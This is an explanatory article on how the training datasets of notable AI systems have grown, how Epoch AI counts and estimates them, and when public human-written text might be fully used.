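# Growth in the training datasets of notable AI systems, and whether public text will run out

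## What the chart shows and how its data points are counted

The training dataset of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the collection of examples it learns from, such as sentences, photographs, recordings of speech or moments of a game. Developers have used ever larger datasets since the first learning machines of the 1950s. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on long-run global trends, has plotted this growth for the best-known systems, using records collected by the research organisation Epoch AI. The chart ranges from a mechanical mouse from 1950, with 40 data points, to language models with tens of trillions. People wrote most of the text used to train those language models, and they produce a limited amount, so researchers now ask whether the public supply will last.

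A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens: common words stay whole, and rarer ones break into parts. In English, three words come to about four tokens. As training proceeds, the software compares the model's predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Veronika Samborska, in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), likened parameters to knobs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For ordinary language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, has a rule of thumb:

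training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × data points × passes

A pass is one run through the whole dataset. The factor is six because a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for instance, has 70 billion parameters and made one pass over 2 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Anyone who knows a model's compute and number of parameters can also use the rule to estimate how much text it processed.

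Our World in Data uses a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by ten. On an ordinary axis one metre tall, with the 36 trillion data points of Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) at the top, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) would sit about one centimetre above the bottom, and GPT-1 (2018) about three hundredths of a millimetre. On the logarithmic axis both are easy to see, and growth at a constant yearly rate forms a straight line. But large errors look small, since a value that is double the correct one appears less than a third of a step too high.

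### The chart and the database behind it

In November 2026 Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models, according to its *Records*, and 1,128 of them met at least one test of notability. A model counts as notable if it beat the best earlier results, if other researchers cited it heavily, if more than a million people used it each month, if its training cost more than $1 million, or if it has historical importance. Staff can also add models at their discretion. The citation threshold is 5,000 in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* but 1,000 on the database's home page. The cost threshold rises to 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model to date once that figure exceeds $1 million.

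A system must also have learned something in practice. SNARC, a neural learning machine from the early 1950s, qualifies because of its historical significance, but a theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not, because nobody trained a model for it.

These rules make the chart a record of prominent systems, which are often large. A costly training run is enough for a model to be included, and when a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute. Coverage is also uneven over time. As of June 2026, the database had 215 models from before 2010, which staff had found mainly in textbooks and reviews, and 3,306 from later years. The early sample is too small to estimate the size of a typical dataset in the 1970s.

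Until at least August 2026, Our World in Data published this as a separate chart, *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026). By 30 November, the old address opened a combined chart, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* (2026), which lets readers choose between training compute, parameters and training data.

The chart's first entry is Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. The mouse felt its way through a maze, and relay circuits stored the route. Each wall it bumped into counts as one data point, and there were 40. Samborska also gave the mouse 40 parameters on the same grounds, and Epoch AI lists its training compute as 40 operations. The same count of walls is therefore used for dataset size, parameters and training compute, which are distinct quantities in a modern model, so Theseus is a poor baseline for any calculation.

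Later entries are more clearly defined. ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle project of 1988, was trained on 1,200 pictures of roads. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. For language models, Epoch AI's table runs from 6.4 million data points for a Johns Hopkins model of 2010 to a billion for GPT-1 and 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Qwen3 used more than twice as many as Llama 3 a year later. The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. A gap that wide between two models released together is suspicious, so the larger number is better left out of any claim about the largest training dataset.

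### What counts as one data point

No single unit suits text, pictures and games alike. In *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, its counting guide, Epoch AI picked a unit for each kind of task:

| Task | One data point | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | a word | GPT-3: 499 billion tokens × 0.75 = 374 billion words |
| Speech recognition | a word | English audio: 13,680 words an hour |
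| Image classification | an image | ResNet (2015): 1.28 million images |
| Image captioning | an image-caption pair | Show and Tell (2015): 82,783 images × 5 captions = 413,915 pairs |
| Translation | a word of the input language, or a sentence pair | an English-French collection: 36 million pairs |
| Games and other trial-and-error learning | a timestep | an Atari-playing program (2013): 10 million frames |

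Epoch AI considered using bytes, the unit of computer storage, as a common measure of dataset size, but byte counts include redundant data. A picture in 4K resolution has several times as many pixels as the same picture in ordinary high definition, yet it doesn't teach a model several times as much. Compressing the files first would remove some of the redundancy, but the result would then depend on the compression method. Measures from information theory come closest to capturing how much there is to learn from a dataset. However, the best known of them, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data), is impossible to compute in general, and the others are hard to estimate.

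Counting data points has the opposite fault, because it ignores how large each one is. A 16-by-16-pixel icon has 256 pixels and a 4K photograph has about 8.3 million, but each counts as one image. Captions and sentence pairs also count as one each, whatever their length. This is tolerable within one field, since datasets of photographs, for example, are similar enough to compare. Counts from different fields aren't comparable, because nobody has a way to convert between images, words and video game frames. ResNet's 1.28 million images appear at the same height on the chart as a language model's 1.28 million words, so readers can't tell from the chart which system had more to learn from.

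Comparing token counts can be misleading when models train on different kinds of data. *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's table of the systems with the largest training runs, lists Cosmos, Nvidia's 2025 video model, at 9,000 trillion tokens, 250 times the figure for Qwen3. Those tokens come from video and other inputs, including 20 million hours of robotics and driving data. Each one is a fragment of footage and has no fixed relation to a word.

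For text, Epoch AI preferred to count words rather than tokens because developers split text into tokens in different ways. To convert tokens to words, its staff multiply the token count by 0.75 for English, German and Spanish, and by 1 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They describe these factors as mainly guesstimates and aim only for the right order of magnitude.

Dataset size does not include repeated use of the same data. Our World in Data gives the example of a person who learns to recognise birds from 100 photographs. The dataset size is 100, however many times the person studies them. Training compute already includes repeated passes, so leaving them out of dataset size keeps the two quantities separate. It also makes dataset size the right measure to compare with the supply of text, since repeated passes require no new text. Epoch AI records the number of passes in a separate field,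 but has filled it in for only 809 of the 3,731 models. Dataset size also excludes rotated or resized copies of an image, because they take almost no effort to make.

The definition is hard to apply to game-playing programs, which start without a dataset and produce their own data as they play. The Atari program in the table kept its most recent million frames in memory and learned from them repeatedly. Epoch AI counts all 10 million frames that the program trained for. The guide discusses measuring how much the program learned from each step, but published papers rarely contain enough detail for that.

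### Checking the entries

In August 2026, Our World in Data gave the unit for language data as words in the chart's subtitle but as individual tokens in the notes underneath. A word is about a third longer than a token, so the size of a dataset depends on which unit is used.

The data records some training datasets in words and others in tokens. According to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, staff converted the 3.6 trillion tokens of Google's PaLM 2 into 2.7 trillion words, and the 9 trillion tokens of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B into 6.75 trillion words. But they entered Llama 3.1 405B as 15.6 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-72B as 18 trillion tokens. The two practices overlap in time. Llama 3, from April 2024, is in tokens, while Nemotron-4, from that June, is in words.

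Epoch AI's table counts one Llama 2 model's training data in words and another's in tokens. It lists 1.5 trillion data points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2.0 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model's training compute, 8.4 × 10^22 operations, corresponds to 2 trillion tokens. So both models processed the same amount of text, and the 1.5 trillion figure is 2 trillion tokens converted to words.

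Three sources give different sizes for the training dataset of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Samborska put it at about 4 billion tokens, or 3 billion words. In *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, Epoch AI estimated 8 billion words by multiplying the 40 gigabytes of text that OpenAI had reported by an assumed 200 million English words per gigabyte. Epoch AI's later table lists 11 billion. If that figure counts tokens, it equals about 8.3 billion words, which is close to the earlier estimate. Both Epoch AI figures would then be nearly three times Samborska's, and Samborska's article doesn't show how the lower figure was derived.

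The gap for GPT-4 looks worse but is easier to explain. Samborska's article gives the size of the training data as almost 13 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's table gives it as 4.9 trillion data points. The note behind the table entry starts from the same 13 trillion, a secondhand figure that OpenAI has not confirmed. It converts tokens to words at 0.75 words per token, then halves the result on the assumption that the model went through the text twice (13 × 0.75 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.9). Samborska therefore counted everything the model processed, while Epoch AI counted the text once, in words. The choice affects Samborska's comparison with English Wikipedia, which had about 4.6 billion words. GPT-4's training text equals over 2,000 Wikipedias with repeats and somewhat more than 1,000 without them.

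The chart's entry for GPT-3 is too high by a factor of at least 1.7. The chart is meant to count the data a model learned from, but the 374 billion words listed for GPT-3 are the size of the whole collection that OpenAI assembled, or 499 billion tokens. A model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have needed about 5.2 × 10^23 operations to process the collection once. Epoch AI puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.1 × 10^23 operations, enough to process only about 295 billion tokens.

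Translation has a different inconsistency. The counting guide's summary table gives the unit as words in the input language, but its detailed text gives it as sentence pairs. The guide's worked example counts 36 million sentence pairs for an influential 2014 translation model. The later table lists 350 million data points for what appears to be the same model. This tenfold difference comes from the choice of unit alone, since the model's developers reported using 348 million words.

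The largest mistake is an arithmetic error in the guide's worked example for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that Baidu built in 2015 and trained on 11,940 hours of English recordings. At the guide's own rate of 228 words a minute, or 13,680 an hour, that makes about 163 million words. The example instead multiplies the hours by 820,800, which is 228 × 60 × 60, so its answer of 9.8 billion is 60 times too large. If anyone copied that figure into the database, the entry would sit almost two full steps too high on the chart. Speech has few entries, so one such error could distort the trend for the whole field.

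### How far off an entry can be

Epoch AI gives almost every model a confidence grade. According to its *Changelog*, each grade has represented a 90% confidence interval since June 2024. "Confident" means the true value is likely within a factor of about 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Our World in Data repeats Epoch AI's examples: a model is graded Confident if its lab publishes how many chips it used and for how long, Likely if the estimate is based on a detailed leak, and Speculative if it is a best guess, such as an estimate from other models with similar abilities.

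The grade reflects whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. That is usually compute, so the dataset figure may be reliable even when the grade is poor. A good grade also doesn't rule out a mix-up of units, because a figure of 15 trillion may be an accurate count of tokens but wrong as a count of words.

Most of these errors are hard to see on an axis that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Confusing words with tokens moves an entry by about an eighth of an order of magnitude, and even an error by a factor of 30 moves it by only one and a half. No plausible set of errors could therefore undo the climb from thousands of data points to trillions. The errors matter more when comparing individual models. PaLM 2 is listed at 2.7 trillion words, graded Likely, and GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion, graded Speculative, so nobody can tell from these entries which model had the larger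 dataset. If entries shifted from words to tokens over the years, that would also make a fitted growth rate slightly too high.

Missing entries may distort the recent end of the chart more than wrong ones do. *Compute-intensive models* leaves the dataset size blank for xAI's Grok-3, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the companies did not disclose it. Most of the largest entries for language models come from developers that let others download their models, such as Meta and Alibaba. The largest datasets in use could therefore be much larger than any on the chart.

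The choice between words and tokens matters most when someone compares a model's dataset with all existing text, as Epoch AI does in its forecast of when developers will have used the public supply. Eighteen trillion words would use a third more of that supply than 18 trillion tokens.

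## How fast training datasets have grown

On the chart's logarithmic axis, the slope of a straight line gives the growth rate. To find it, researchers take the base-10 logarithm of each model's dataset size, plot it against the publication date, and fit the line that comes closest to all the points:

log₁₀(dataset size) = a + g × year

The slope g is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Dataset size grows by a factor of 10^g each year and doubles every 3.6 ÷ g months. At a slope of 0.38, for example, dataset size grows by a factor of 2.4 each year and doubles every nine and a half months. Small differences in slope compound, so over ten years a slope of 0.22 multiplies dataset size by about 160, and a slope of 0.38 by about 6,300.

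### The published estimates

Epoch AI fitted its first trend lines for dataset size in 2022, to 79 language systems and 55 vision systems. In 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised their 2022 Epoch AI paper, *Will we run out of data?*, and fitted a steeper line using only large language models. Our World in Data found that dataset size doubled every nine to ten months across systems from all fields and tripled each year for large language models alone. The highest estimate is Epoch AI's 3.7 times a year for language models, published with a table of models that ends in August 2025.

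| Estimate | Sample | Period | OOM a year | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2022 fit, vision | 55 systems | to 2022 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 40 months |
| Epoch AI's 2022 fit, language | 79 systems | 1990 to 2022 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues | about 80 large language models | 2010 to 2024 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 9.5 months |
| Our World in Data, all fields | notable systems | 2010 to October 2024 | 0.36 to 0.40 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 9 to 10 months |
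| Our World in Data, language | large language models | since 2010 | 0.48 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Epoch AI, language | language models | 2010 to 2025 | 0.57 | 3.7 | 6.4 months |

The 2022 work also includes trend lines for four other fields, with 10 to 13 systems each, but they are too uncertain to use. For recommendation systems, the slope is 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.47, which could mean anything from no growth to almost tripling every year. Most of those systems competed for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, and so learned from the same data. For drawing programs, the slope is 0.43, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.64. The slope is 0.09 for games and 0.21 for speech, but the largest speech entry is 3 trillion words. At Epoch AI's usual rate of 13,680 words an hour, that would be 25,000 years of audio, so the entry is probably wrong.

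Villalobos and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48 for their slope of 0.38, which corresponds to a doubling time between 7.5 and 13 months. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the same set of models and fitting a new line to each. The interval shows how much the slope depends on which of those models are sampled, but it can't correct for models missing from the database. A tripling each year is at the top of the interval, and growth of 3.7 times a year is above it.

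Part of the disagreement comes from the start date. The 2022 trend line for language goes back to 1990 and includes many years when a notable system could still be trained on a few hundred thousand words. The start date also greatly changes the growth rate within Epoch AI's current table. From the Johns Hopkins model of 2010 to Qwen3, which used 36 trillion data points in April 2025, datasets grew 2.9 times a year. Growth to Qwen3 was only 1.8 times a year from Word2Vec, a 2013 Google model that had already used 33 billion words, but 4.6 times a year from GPT-1 in 2018. Fitting a line to all the models avoids relying on just two of them, but the slope still depends on which models are in the sample.

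The choice of models probably matters more than the start date. A fitted line follows the mid-sized datasets in the sample, which can grow much faster than the largest ones. Of the 16 entries from 2017 in that table, 12 have fewer than 100 million data points, while the smallest entry from 2024 and 2025 has 1.5 trillion. The largest dataset grew about 90-fold, from the 390 billion data points of Google's 2016 translation system to Qwen3's 36 trillion, or 1.7 times a year. Much of the 3.7-fold yearly growth therefore comes from small research models dropping out of the record. The largest datasets are the ones that could exhaust the supply of text, so the 3.7-fold rate is a poor basis for predicting when that might happen.

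The line for all fields also mixes units, and language models are trained on far more data points than image models. If language models make up a growing share of the record, the line gets steeper even when no field's datasets have grown.

Dataset growth can be roughly checked against growth in training compute, which Epoch AI puts at 4.4 times a year since 2010. Our World in Data found that the number of parameters roughly doubled each year. If the number of passes over the data stayed constant, dividing 4.4 by 2 implies that datasets grew about 2.2 times a year. If developers made fewer passes as their datasets got larger, the true rate was higher. The compute and parameter rates cover all fields and slightly different sets of models, but the result is much closer to 2.4 than to 3.7.

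### The break around 2014 to 2016

Epoch AI's 2022 data seemed to show a break in the mid-2010s. Until 2014, some notable language systems were trained on fewer than 200,000 words, but after 2016 virtually all were trained on more than 100 million. Epoch AI suggested that more efficient designs might explain the change, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. But Google published the transformer in June 2017, too late to have started the change.

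In the larger table now available, small datasets also disappear several years later than the 2022 sample of 79 systems suggested. The table has 24 language entries from 2017 onwards with fewer than 100 million data points, only one of them from after 2020. Most of the 24 used one of two standard test collections, of about one and two million words, on which researchers compared new designs. The change in the middle of the decade was in the largest datasets. No entry before 2013 exceeds 850 million data points. Word2Vec then used 33 billion, and by 2016 Google's translation system had used more than ten times as many.

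Image datasets grew in a few large steps. About a third of the vision systems from 1998 to 2016 used either MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from which researchers typically used about 1.3 million. Because researchers kept reusing these two datasets, the fitted trend for those years rose by only 0.11 OOM a year. A few much larger datasets followed, the largest of which was JFT-3B, Google's internal collection of 3 billion images. At 0.09 OOM a year, growing from ImageNet's size to JFT-3B's would have taken 37 years, but it took less than seven, counting from ResNet, a 2015 model trained on ImageNet.

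The 2022 data included almost no datasets of between one million and 100 million images, which the researchers attributed to their small sample. The gap may also exist because developers changed how they got their data. People had labelled ImageNet by hand, whereas the web already has billions of pictures with text beside them. In January 2021 OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, on 400 million image-text pairs. Five months later, Google's ALIGN used 1.6 billion. Epoch AI's table also lists two models from 2022 and 2023 at 1.6 billion.

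### The largest disclosed text datasets since 2024

Meta trained Llama 2 (July 2023) on 2 trillion tokens, Llama 3 (April 2024) on 15 trillion, and Llama 4 (April 2025) on about 30 trillion, some of them from images. Alibaba's training datasets grew twelvefold, from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 (February 2024) to 36 trillion for Qwen3 (April 2025).

No later model in the table below was trained on more tokens than Qwen3. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for the main model of Moonshot, a Chinese developer. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports 28.5 trillion for Zhipu AI's flagship model, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. The largest figure from 2026 is 33 trillion, for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). Arcee AI, a smaller American company, used 17 trillion, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

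| Date | Model | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | about 15 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | about 30 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 15.5 |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 23 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 28.5 |
| February 2026 | Trinity Large | 17 |
| by June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 |
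| July 2026 | Solar Open 2 | about 12 |
| August 2026 | Motif 3 | 12.5 |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon | 22 |

If the largest dataset had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, it would have reached about 140 trillion by November 2026. Even at 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, the low end of Villalobos and colleagues' interval, it would have reached about 95 trillion. Growth in disclosed text datasets therefore appears to have slowed sharply, although the table covers only some of the models released in 2026. Individual developers were still adding data. DeepSeek's total slightly more than doubled in about a year and a half, and Zhipu's rose by 24% in six months.

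The 2026 totals are also harder to compare with earlier ones because developers report how many tokens a model processed, and some of those tokens may be repeats. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the South Korean company Upstage filtered its collection again for quality, then trained the model for another trillion tokens on what remained. Those tokens count toward the training total but don't make the dataset larger. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training an existing K2 model on 15 trillion more tokens of text and other media. With K2's original 15.5 trillion, the total processed is about 30 trillion, but the dataset is smaller if the second run reused material from the first.

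Tokens vary in size. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens, but a single one can span several words, and the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other tokenizers compared in the paper. Some training text is also synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion training tokens are synthetic. The remaining 12 trillion or so are fewer than Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

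A shortage of text is only one possible reason for the slowdown. Most of the recent models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only these active parameters count towards training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so processing 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Meta used about four times as many operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Developers with smaller computing budgets than Meta's may have stopped at 30 trillion tokens because more training would have cost too much.

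### Missing and derived entries

The slowdown might not extend to companies that keep their datasets secret. DeepSeek judged its best 2026 model to be about three to six months behind the leading models, and its main closed competitors were from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI's records list no dataset sizes for earlier models from these three companies.

Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their fit for this reason. As a check, they calculated the dataset size for such models from an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations of training compute, assuming that the developers had followed the compute-optimal rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The result was about 13 trillion tokens, in line with the largest disclosed datasets of the time. But developers often depart from the rule. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than 200 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the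 same compute would mean over 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is good enough to give the size of the closed models' datasets to within an order of magnitude, but not to show whether those datasets have kept growing.

Some entries in the database also look like estimates from compute. The clearest case is the suspicious 150 trillion data points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The rule of thumb for training compute allows a test, with active parameters in place of total parameters. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists active parameters for several models:

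| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens implied (trillions) | Tokens listed by Epoch AI (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 37 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 22 | 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 32 | 23 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | about 5 | 163 | 150 |

All five entries fit the formula, so the match alone doesn't show whether the compute was calculated from the dataset size or the reverse. For the first four models, the guide gives a token count, from which the compute can be calculated. For gpt-oss-120b, it gives only 2.1 million hours of use on Nvidia's H100 chips. When developers don't publish training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch probably did that here, then calculated the dataset size from that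 estimate. The 23 trillion listed for the smaller gpt-oss-20b fits the formula if that model has about 4 billion active parameters, which is plausible for its size, so Epoch may have calculated that figure the same way.

Working backwards in this way can greatly overstate dataset size, because it counts every repeated pass over the data as new data. It also counts reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own answers, if the chip hours include it. One such overestimate barely changes a line fitted to more than a hundred models, but on a plot of the largest datasets it would make the plateau since April 2025 look like a fourfold jump.

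## Epoch AI's forecast of when public text will be fully used

Public text grows much more slowly than training datasets have, so continued growth in dataset size would eventually hit a limit. Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run will need as much text as the whole effective stock, which is their estimate of all the public human-written text good enough to train on, adjusted for using it more than once.

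Developers can train each new model on all the text that earlier models used. Once they have used all public text, though, they could no longer improve each new model by giving it more public text than the last one had. When Fortune (2024) covered the forecast, co-author Tamay Besiroglu compared the situation to a gold rush that depletes a natural resource. The comparison fits the search for new text better than the text itself, which can be reused.

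### The 2022 forecast

The first version of the forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave separate dates for different kinds of data. It distinguished high-quality English text from the much larger stock of low-quality text. The high-quality text was roughly half web pages and half curated sources, such as books and scientific papers. The paper made one projection of demand from the past growth of datasets and another from expected growth in training compute. The table shows the median year of full use, with 90% intervals in brackets.

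| Data | From past dataset growth | From expected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

Despite the early date for high-quality text, Epoch AI's researchers estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They expected developers to learn to use data more efficiently, since nobody had yet had much reason to use less unlabelled data. They got the 20% figure by polling some of Epoch AI's staff and taking the geometric mean of the answers, which is never higher than the ordinary average. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that scaling would stall for lack of data at 10%.

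The forecast was roughly right about demand for training text. It put the stock of high-quality text at roughly 10 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in April 2024. But it greatly underestimated how much text would be usable.

### How much usable text there is

For the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues started with the number of web pages in Google's index. They multiplied it by the average amount of plain text on a page, then converted bytes to tokens (a byte stores about one English letter):

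raw stock = web pages × bytes per page ÷ bytes per token

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Epoch AI treated each input as a range and ran random simulations, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. The median is higher than 440 trillion probably because the ranges are lopsided. For example, a token could take between 2 and 5 bytes, and the low values raise the total more than the high ones reduce it.

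The number of pages is the least certain input, with an interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. To estimate it, the researchers searched Google for 100 words whose frequency they had measured in a large sample of web text. For example, if a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, Google's index contains about 250 billion pages. The researchers took the result counts from Google's interface for programmers. The ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words, and using those counts would have roughly halved the estimated stock of text.

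As a check, Epoch AI estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total. The total includes text on closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper limit for the public web.

Much of the raw stock is too poor in quality to help a model. The researchers judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. The low end matches an experiment in which the best results came from keeping only a tenth of a raw web collection. Text quality has no standard measure, so the researchers considered one dataset better than another of similar size if it produced a better model.

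The researchers then accounted for training on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments had suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. They capped the multiplier at five because getting close to 15 would take many inefficient passes over the data.

If we take middling values, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and using each of those three times gives about 300 trillion. This matches Villalobos and colleagues' published estimate of the effective stock, which has a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. A training run at full use might therefore go through about 100 trillion distinct tokens three times, rather than needing 300 trillion distinct tokens.

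Epoch AI assumes that the stock also grows, by 0 to 10% a year. The evidence is contradictory, since Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade while the number of internet users kept rising. The exact rate matters little, because raising it from 10% to 20% for ten years would add about 0.4 orders of magnitude to the stock, roughly as much as datasets grew in a single year.

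### How fast developers would reach the limit

Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to two projections of demand for training data. One continues the past trend, in which the largest dataset grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, it would grow from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in a little under four years.

The other projection starts from the compute that developers are likely to have. It assumes compute-optimal training, which means dividing a fixed amount of compute between model size and data to get the best possible model. For ordinary models this takes about 20 tokens per parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the model has D/20 parameters, and the rule of thumb for training compute C becomes:

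C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so D = √(20C/6)

If C is 5 × 10^28 operations, D is about 4 × 10^14 (400 trillion) tokens, for a model with about 20 trillion parameters. The effective stock is expected to grow from 300 trillion tokens to roughly that size by 2028. D grows with the square root of C, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text.

The two projections stay close until about 2030, after which the second grows more slowly because electricity, chip production and money limit the growth of compute. Villalobos and colleagues combine the two and estimate a median date of 2028 for full use of public text, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

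Two findings account for most of the forecast's move from 2024 to 2028. Carefully filtered web text had produced better models than curated collections, which multiplied the estimate of high-quality text by five. Experiments had also shown that models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. The effective stock was about 30 times larger than the old 10 trillion tokens. Because datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, this increase delays the date when the text is fully used by less than four years.

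### Overtraining

Many developers overtrain their models, using more data and fewer parameters than is compute-optimal. The resulting model is somewhat weaker for the same training compute, but it is cheaper to run because it needs fewer operations to generate each token.

Overtraining by a factor of five means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. At the same compute, this takes about 2.2 times as much data, not five times, because the model shrinks as the dataset grows. Replacing 20 with 100 in the formula gives √(100C/6), which is √5 times the original amount. The number of parameters falls by the same factor.

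Datasets grew by about 2.4 times a year, so needing 2.2 times as much text means the stock would be fully used roughly a year earlier, in 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and brings the date forward by about two and a half years, to 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how far developers might overtrain by modelling a company that divides its compute between training a model and running it for customers, who use the model more if it is better or cheaper. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to a factor of about 100, depending on how strongly customers responded to quality and price. The 2025 date therefore depended on a fairly extreme assumption about customers. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version was overtrained by a factor of nearly 100, but the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of only about 10, and overtraining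 takes more compute as models get larger.

Once text is scarce, developers could train ever larger models on a fixed dataset. Epoch AI estimated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute under compute-optimal scaling. It would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, enough for three to six years of slowing progress. After that, extra parameters would hardly help, because the remaining errors would come from the limited data.

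### The forecast against the record so far

If the largest dataset had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it would have reached 36 trillion in 2025 and about 86 trillion in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3 did reach 36 trillion in 2025, but the largest disclosed total for 2026, DeepSeek's 33 trillion, is well under half of the projected 86 trillion.

This fits the median forecast poorly but is not clearly outside the forecast's full range. The forecast started from 10 trillion tokens, and the slowest growth in its 95% interval leads to about 35 trillion in 2026. If growth of 2.4 times a year resumed from Qwen3's 36 trillion at the end of 2026, the largest dataset would reach 300 trillion in the spring of 2029, or about a year later at the slowest rate.

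The largest closed models may have used more text, but their compute limits how much. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Under the compute-optimal rule, that is enough for 41 trillion tokens. Using all public text would take 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives 2028, in line with the forecast. But Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, and counting from then gives mid-2029.

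Anthropic disclosed a lower figure for its own models in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with under 10^26 operations. The total includes the later stages of training as well as the initial learning from text, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

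The compute-optimal rule gives at most about 18 trillion tokens for 10^26 operations, but overtraining could raise that considerably:

| Tokens per parameter | Example | Trillions of tokens at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | compute-optimal rule | 18 |
| 60 | one guess for recent Claude models | 32 |
| 100 | fivefold overtraining | 41 |
| about 670 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 106 |
| about 1,640 | Qwen3-235B | 165 |

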